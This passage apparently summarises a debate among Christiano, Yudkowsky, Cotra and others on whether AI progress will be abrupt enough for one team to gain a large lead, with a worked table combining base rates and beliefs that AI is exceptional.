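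Someone replying to that estimate expected new abilities such as long-term memory to improve gradually, but thought their usefulness could still jump. Suppose a job takes a person four hours, and checking an AI's work on it takes one. As the AI improves, the human time needed falls towards one hour. Once the AI is reliable enough that nobody needs to check its work, the time falls to zero. The first team to cross this threshold could turn a small technical lead into a large commercial one.

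### Which disagreements can past cases settle?

Cotra said AI Impacts investigated how often someone finds an innovation that greatly improves a technology already receiving many resources. Past cases can help answer that question, and can also show whether new methods usually start out worse and whether large gains become rarer as a field grows. Better data on any of these questions could change Christiano's mind or Yudkowsky's, although Yudkowsky would regard much of it as irrelevant.

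Past cases are much less useful for judging whether a simple, general learning method exists and how much work it would need. Rob Bensinger, who took part in the conversation with Christiano and colleagues, imagined two worlds that differ only in whether such an algorithm is within reach, and saw no reason why bridge sizes would increase more abruptly in one than in the other. Richard Ngo, another participant, thought there could be a weak connection, since large breakthroughs should be more common in every field in a world whose principles are easy to discover and use.

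Short-term forecasts don't separate the two views very well either. Christiano offered to bet on almost any measurable quantity, but Yudkowsky expected that both of them would consult the same trends and give similar answers.

The chance that one idea will put a small team far ahead depends heavily on whether AI is an exception to the pattern of past technologies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance is 5% or 10% if AI follows that pattern and 80% if it works the way Yudkowsky or Byrnes expects. The overall chance is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is.

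| Chance that AI is an exception | Overall chance if past cases imply 5% | Overall chance if past cases imply 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8% | 10.7% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 17% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 45% |

Doubling the base rate nearly doubles the forecast of someone who is almost sure that AI resembles other technologies. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that AI is different would hardly change their forecast, and would learn more from evidence about how learning works in brains and machines.
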